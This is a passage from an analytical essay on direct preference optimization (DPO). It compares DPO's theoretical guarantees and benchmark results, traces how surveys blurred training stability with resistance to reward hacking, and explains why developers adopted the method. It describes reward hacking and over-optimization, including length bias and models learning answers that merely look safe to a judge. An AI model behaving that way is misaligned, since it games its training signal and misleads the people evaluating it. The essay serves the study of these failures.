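Pessimism helps with Type I but not Type II, because lowering the score of a poorly covered response does further harm if the response is good. Rashidinejad and Tian construct a Type II case with three responses in which DPO, IPO, χPO and DPO with a supervised loss each have at least a 10% chance of making a good starting model clearly worse. For IPO and χPO, the proof covers coefficients up to 1. This doesn't contradict the single-policy guarantees, because the data cover the starting model poorly.

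POWER-DL combines a pessimistic loss with labels that change during training. For rarely compared pairs, the labels move toward the model's existing preferences, so those pairs soon stop affecting the model. Developers must also tune coefficients that set how far to trust the data over the starting model. The table gives length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0 for models with eight billion parameters. "Existing" means responses from a published dataset, and "own" means responses sampled from the starting model and ranked by a reward model.

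| Method | HelpSteer2, existing | UltraFeedback, existing | HelpSteer2, own | UltraFeedback, own |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 18.5% | 22.5% | 40.9% | 44.2% |
| IPO | 20.1% | 10.6% | 43.0% | 36.6% |
| DPO with supervised loss | 18.3% | 19.1% | 39.9% | 46.0% |
| χPO | 11.1% | 13.2% | 42.1% | 44.3% |
| POWER-DL | 31.5% | 27.0% | 47.2% | 49.0% |

χPO did much worse than DPO on existing data and about as well or slightly better on the model's own responses. Its guarantee assumes data of the second kind, so the theory may explain the pattern, although the starting models also differed. DPO with a supervised loss beat plain DPO in only one of the four settings. A single-policy guarantee is evidently no assurance of a better model in practice.

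### A bias that all raters share

Every guarantee here measures success by the reward that produced the labels. The proofs for χPO, PEPO and DPO with a supervised loss also assume that this reward produced the labels according to the Bradley–Terry model. Without that assumption, preferences can be circular, and Huang and colleagues show that no algorithm can then have a single-policy guarantee, however many pairs it trains on.

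Even when preferences fit the model, the reward behind the labels can differ from true quality. If raters favor longer answers regardless of quality, a method with a perfect guarantee would learn that preference accurately.

The mechanisms behind pessimism can't detect raters' shared bias toward long answers either. Long answers may be well covered, in which case χPO won't be pessimistic about them. A supervised loss on preferred responses trains the model to imitate answers that are longer on average. PEPO's policies learn from different pairs but from the same population of raters, so they will all favor longer answers. Rashidinejad and Tian leave the interaction between chance errors and a wrongly specified reward to future work. Correcting a shared bias requires information from outside the labels, such as prior knowledge that raters favor length or a separate test of whether the answers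 are right.

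## How the two senses were merged and what that did to adoption

Some writers treated DPO's lack of a reward model as protection against reward hacking, though they seem to have implied this more often than they said it outright. They usually listed reward hacking and unstable training among the faults of RLHF, then introduced DPO as the alternative. There is little sign that either the implied or the outright claim led developers to adopt DPO, which appears to have spread mainly because it needed little compute and was easy to use.

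### Claims about smoother training

Many descriptions of DPO as stable clearly concern optimization. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) says DPO trains more stably than PPO, which it describes as sensitive to hyperparameters. *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) calls training with DPO a "stable, offline (supervised) optimization procedure". In his lecture on DPO, Lambert lists "simpler, more stable, fast to iterate on data" among its advantages. He warns in the same lecture that a policy trained with a small β can over-optimize, so he evidently doesn't use "stable" to mean robust to Goodhart effects.

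The claim about smooth training became firmer as it spread. The abstract of the 2023 DPO paper by Rafailov and colleagues describes DPO as stable. *A Comprehensive Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* repeats that description almost word for word, but presents it as something that research has demonstrated "in various applications". One of the three papers it cites as support is the 2023 paper itself, which measured neither gradient noise nor how much DPO's results varied across seeds.

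### Reward hacking as a reason to drop the reward model

The two senses start to merge when one list of RLHF's faults includes both unstable training and reward hacking. An undated tutorial by ApXML describes the reinforcement learning phase as "sensitive to implementation details and prone to issues like reward hacking", then presents DPO as a more streamlined approach that skips the explicit reward model. A newcomer could easily conclude that DPO prevents reward hacking, though the passage doesn't state this.

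The introduction to *A Comprehensive Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* follows the same order at greater length. It mentions the tuning and computing power needed to keep reinforcement learning stable, then lists problems with explicit reward models, including reward hacking and poor generalization. The next paragraph presents methods without reinforcement learning as a way "to avoid the aforementioned limitations of RLHF". Yet the first methods it describes sample several responses and score them with a reward model, so they can still exploit that model's errors. Shortly afterwards, the survey lists reward hacking as a research question for DPO too, so it acknowledges that the problem remains even though its introduction suggests otherwise.

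The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) contains a milder version of this merging. It warns that a poorly trained reward model can greatly harm policy learning, then introduces DPO as a method that doesn't need to model rewards explicitly. This accurately describes the training procedure but leaves out that DPO's implicit reward can also be poorly trained.

Presenting the ideas in this order doesn't prove that a writer confused the two senses. The abstract of the 2024 paper on over-optimization in direct methods also describes reward hacking as a prominent problem with RLHF before introducing DPO as an alternative, yet the paper shows that DPO over-optimizes.

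*Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), another survey, comes closer to giving practical advice. It lists "overfitting monitoring" among the burdens of RLHF with PPO, along with running several models and collecting two sets of data, and says DPO was proposed to relieve them. A developer who took this literally might monitor a DPO run less closely, which would be a mistake because DPO's loss and accuracy reveal little about the quality of the policy's responses.

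### An outright claim that DPO avoids over-optimization

The clearest example is in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (Dai, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which states that DPO and a variant with an added supervised loss do not rely on a reward model during training, "thereby avoiding reward over-optimization problems".

They define the problem narrowly. In reinforcement learning, the policy explores and produces responses unlike those in the reward model's training data, and the reward model may overrate them. Dai and colleagues measured this in three PPO runs with different seeds. They called a response "supported" if it contained only tokens that were reasonably likely given the preference data. For supported responses, the reward model agreed with a gold model on 72–76% of comparisons with the starting model's responses. For unsupported responses,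 which became more common as training went on, agreement dropped to 58–62%.

Offline DPO doesn't generate and score responses during training, so it avoids this particular problem by definition. But Dai and colleagues acknowledge that DPO can overfit its dataset, which they call "a different manner of over-optimization", and can favor responses unlike those in the data. A reader who sees only the sentence about avoiding over-optimization would miss this distinction.

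The results they give in support are win rates between trained models:

| Method | Against the starting model | Against PPO | Against BSPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 65.9% | 62.3% | 26.3% |
| DPO with supervised loss | 70.6% | 66.6% | 29.7% |

BSPO, the paper's own method, uses reinforcement learning and a reward model but assigns a low value to unsupported tokens. It beat DPO in about three quarters of comparisons, so these results give little support for removing the reward model. DPO's win over PPO is consistent with PPO having over-optimized. But the win rates don't show what happens to DPO as the KL budget grows, so they can't establish that DPO avoided over-optimization in the broader sense.

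### Writers who expected DPO to be less robust

Other researchers drew the opposite conclusion from DPO's lack of a reward model. *Weak-to-Strong Preference Optimization* (2024) warns that skipping the reward model may produce a policy that is "less regularized and robust compared to RLHF". This argument comes from the paper that introduced IPO, which held that a reward model usually underfits its data and that this helps regularize the policy. Suppose response A beats response B in every comparison, but the reward model stops training at a reward gap of 2. With β at 0.5, the best policy under RLHF multiplies the odds of A over B by about 55, whereas the DPO loss would keep pushing the odds up. DPO can also underfit if developers stop training early.

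*A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* keeps the two senses of "stable" apart. It credits DPO with smoother training but describes it as particularly prone to length bias and to overfitting noisy data. Part of its explanation is that reward models typically produce scores within a fixed range, such as −3 to 3, while DPO's log-ratio is unbounded. That contrast is doubtful, because the standard reward model ends in a linear layer, whose output is also unbounded.

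*Weights-Rotated Preference Optimization for Large Language Models* (2025) draws the contrast most sharply, criticizing RLHF for unstable training and DPO for reward hacking. Its example is a DPO-trained model that gives long answers to simple queries, with meaningless repetitions. The paper links this to weight changes that make the model's internal representations redundant, and proposes constraining both the weights and the output probabilities. But meaningless repetition could also be a sign of collapse. Calling it reward hacking can blur the two senses in the other direction, by treating an optimization failure as exploitation of the preference signal.

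Xu and colleagues had made the main point in April 2024, arguing that DPO has "a similar generalization issue" even though it avoids reward modeling. Anyone following the research could therefore have found a direct rebuttal of the immunity claim within a year of DPO's release.

### Why developers chose DPO

In May 2023, few developers of open models had a working PPO system they could use instead of DPO. Lambert recalls that many groups were struggling to reproduce RLHF, and that most models described as aligned had only been through supervised fine-tuning. For these groups, the realistic alternative to DPO was often no preference training at all, so they could think DPO worth trying without believing that it resisted reward hacking.

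Zephyr-β, released in October 2023, and Tülu 2, released that fall, showed that DPO could produce good open models. Meta's Llama 3 Instruct, NVIDIA's Nemotron-4 340B and Tülu 3 followed in 2024. Lambert, the first author of the Tülu 3 report, thinks DPO's greatest impact was letting more people experiment with preference training, because DPO needs less compute, is simpler to implement, and is easier to get working on both toy problems and production models.

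The third reason is close to optimization stability, so that sense of "stable" probably contributed to adoption. A small team benefits a lot from a method that works after a few attempts, even if a specialist could get slightly better results from PPO.

*Unpacking DPO and PPO* gives a similar account of the savings and notes that generating responses during training, which DPO avoids, is usually slow. In *Direct Preference Optimization (DPO)*, an overview for practitioners, Wolfe says the method became a standard algorithm because of its performance and practicality.

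DPO's results were also good enough. Lambert judges that direct methods are "a hair behind" reinforcement learning in controlled comparisons, but considers the choice of algorithm far less important than the starting model and the data. DPO lets developers change the data and test the result quickly. Suppose a team has the resources for either one PPO run or three DPO runs on different datasets. If the best dataset improves the model by more than PPO would have, DPO is the better choice despite its lower ceiling.

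Companies that sell fine-tuning have also emphasized cost. When Microsoft added DPO to its Azure OpenAI Service in December 2024, Muralidharan (2024) described it as "computationally lighter and faster than RLHF while being equally effective at alignment". Microsoft used the same wording when it later offered DPO for GPT-4.1 models. "Equally effective" is too strong as a general claim, given how much safer PPO made the model in Xu and colleagues' experiments, but it refers to overall results, not reward hacking.

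The history of SLiC-HF, another direct method, suggests that avoiding reinforcement learning wasn't enough to make a method popular. Lambert considers it the first modern method of this type, but it did not catch on, for a combination of reasons he finds hard to separate.

### Repairs to DPO

Developers and researchers soon began to modify DPO, and their changes show which problems they noticed.

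The usual response to likelihood displacement is to add a likelihood loss, the same kind of term that Liu and colleagues derived from pessimism. *A Comprehensive Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* describes experiments in which the log-probabilities of preferred responses barely rose under ordinary DPO but rose noticeably with the added term. In the tests by Dai and colleagues, the added term also raised DPO's win rate against the starting model by almost five points.

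DPO's implicit reward adds up log-ratios over all the tokens in a response, so a small increase per token counts for more in a long answer. An average log-ratio of 0.05 per token adds up to 5 over 100 tokens and 10 over 200. Length-normalized DPO divides by the number of tokens, so both answers score 0.05. Liquid AI used this version for its LFM2 models in 2025, according to Lambert.

Conservative DPO softens the labels by assuming that a fixed share of them are wrong. If that share is 10%, the loss for a pair is lowest when the model gives the preferred response a 90% chance of winning, an implicit reward gap of 2.2. Ordinary DPO would keep widening the gap. Offset DPO requires a larger gap when the preference is stronger.

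*A Comprehensive Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* covers one method that sets β for each batch based on data quality and another that sets it for each pair. It also describes a study in which weakening the KL constraint improved performance up to a point and then made it worse. The same pattern appeared in the over-optimization experiments, and it shows why β needs tuning.

Tülu 3 found that some of the responses in the preference pairs should come from the model being trained, so that DPO works on text the model would actually write. Olmo 3 and SmolLM3, two open models from 2025, were instead trained on pairs in which Qwen3 32B wrote the preferred response and the much smaller Qwen3 0.6B wrote the rejected one. This follows the "delta learning" hypothesis that the difference between the two responses matters more than which models wrote them.

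Delta learning departs from the theory of coverage. χPO's guarantee requires the reference policy to have generated the responses, but in delta learning two other models wrote them. From these pairs, the policy also learns any consistent difference between the two Qwen models, including differences in style unrelated to quality. Good benchmark results with such data are evidence that DPO can work without the theoretical conditions, but they don't provide the guarantee.

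Developers now get most of their preference labels from a strong language model instead of from people. Lambert notes that models such as GPT-4 tend to rate long answers and answers that resemble their own higher. DPO then trains the new model to produce such answers. If developers also use GPT-4 to evaluate the trained model, they may mistake the learned bias for an improvement.

### Did the confusion drive adoption?

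If developers had chosen DPO because they thought it was immune to reward hacking, we would expect them to have said so. Lambert's textbook chapter and lecture together mention nine models trained with DPO or a close variant, from Zephyr-β to Nemotron 3, and he attributes none of these choices to resistance to hacking. His account is one researcher's retrospective, though he is well placed to discuss the Tülu models. Counting the reasons given in each developer's own report would be a stronger test, especially for companies such as Meta and NVIDIA, whose decisions he describes from outside.

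The dates also count against a large effect. Zephyr-β and Tülu 2 came out in 2023. The dated texts described above that present DPO as a way around reward hacking are from 2024 and 2025, so they can't have caused that early adoption. People may have made the same inference informally in 2023, but developers already had strong practical reasons to try DPO.

Developers also kept adopting DPO after researchers had published evidence that it is not immune to over-optimization. By the middle of 2024, Xu and colleagues had shown that DPO can find any policy that exploits a learned reward model, and Rafailov and colleagues had measured over-optimization in DPO directly. Tülu 3 still used DPO that November, and at least four model families used it in 2025. If developers had chosen DPO mainly because they believed it was immune, this evidence should have deterred some of them.

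Lambert describes β as a setting that balances over-optimization, so he doesn't believe DPO is immune to it. He still advises most practitioners to begin preference training with a direct method such as DPO and synthetic data, because this approach is simple and performs well. Repairs such as length normalization also suggest that developers knew DPO could pick up shortcuts from its training data.

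It is harder to tell whether developers skipped checks for over-optimization. A report might not mention such a check because the developers thought it unnecessary, lacked the budget for it, or ran it but thought it too routine to describe. The omission would so be only weak evidence that they confused the two senses of "stable". Skipping the check would still matter for safety, whatever the reason, because a developer who doesn't look for over-optimization can miss it.

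The confusion could have affected how closely developers monitored training. The survey that lists "overfitting monitoring" among the burdens DPO relieves gives readers a reason to monitor less. Lambert also describes DPO's KL distance as static because β sets the solution that training moves toward. The distance is fixed at the ideal optimum, but in the 2024 experiments KL kept rising during training, and quality could fall well before the end of a run. A developer who thinks that choosing β fixes the distance might see no need to measure it. Both misunderstandings could plausibly have caused harm, but there is no direct evidence of how often they did.

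The confusion has had a clearer effect on terminology. Dai and colleagues define reward over-optimization more narrowly than Rafailov and colleagues do, so they can conclude that DPO avoids it even though the 2024 experiments found it in DPO. The two papers differ mostly in their definitions, but a reader comparing them could think their results contradict each other.

### The return to reinforcement learning

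Reinforcement learning regained popularity with the rise of reasoning models, which write out long chains of steps before answering. Developers train these models mainly with reinforcement learning, often using verifiable rewards, where a program checks the answer, for instance by comparing it with the known solution to a math problem. Lambert expects this to renew investment in reinforcement learning for human preferences too, because better infrastructure will make it more robust and secure its small lead over direct methods.

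This fits the explanation that cost and ease drove the original adoption. A lab that has already built a reliable reinforcement learning system saves less by using DPO, so the same small difference in quality can now decide which method it chooses. DPO's appeal could therefore decline even if the method became no less robust and developers became no more aware of its flaws.

DPO has kept a place in training pipelines, often as one stage among several. Lambert gives these examples from 2025:

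| Model | Release | Use of DPO |
|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 | July | on reasoning traces, after supervised fine-tuning |
| Olmo 3 | November | on reasoning traces, after supervised fine-tuning |
| LFM2 | November | length-normalized, on partly fresh data, before reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards |
| Nemotron 3 | December | combined with a related loss in one offline stage, on data scored by a reward model |

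The Nemotron 3 pipeline reintroduces a separate reward model, which scores the data before training rather than the policy's responses during training. Training therefore can't keep pushing the policy toward new responses that the reward model overrates, but any bias in the scores still affects the data the policy learns from. The same applies when a model such as GPT-4 labels the preference pairs. For many current pipelines, the premise that DPO involves no reward model is therefore true only of the DPO step itself.

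The LFM2 pipeline applies reinforcement learning after DPO, the kind of sequence *Pessimism's Paradox* investigates, so a β that works well for DPO alone may not be the best choice for LFM2.

Lambert thinks that DPO works well for models such as Olmo 3, whose training data comes from many teacher models, but that it may contribute less in cleaner training recipes. He thinks most labs have the engineering resources to use methods with higher peak performance. He describes DPO as a path to "a good/solid model, but not to the best model".

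DPO also remains available to companies that fine-tune existing models. In February 2026, Microsoft (2026) listed "Safety & Harmfulness Reduction" among the best uses of DPO, alongside matching a brand's tone of voice. Slightly exaggerating a preferred tone may do a customer little harm, but a model that learns to give answers that merely look safe to the judge could do much more. Customers who use DPO for safety therefore have more reason to test the finished model with a judge that was not used to label the data.
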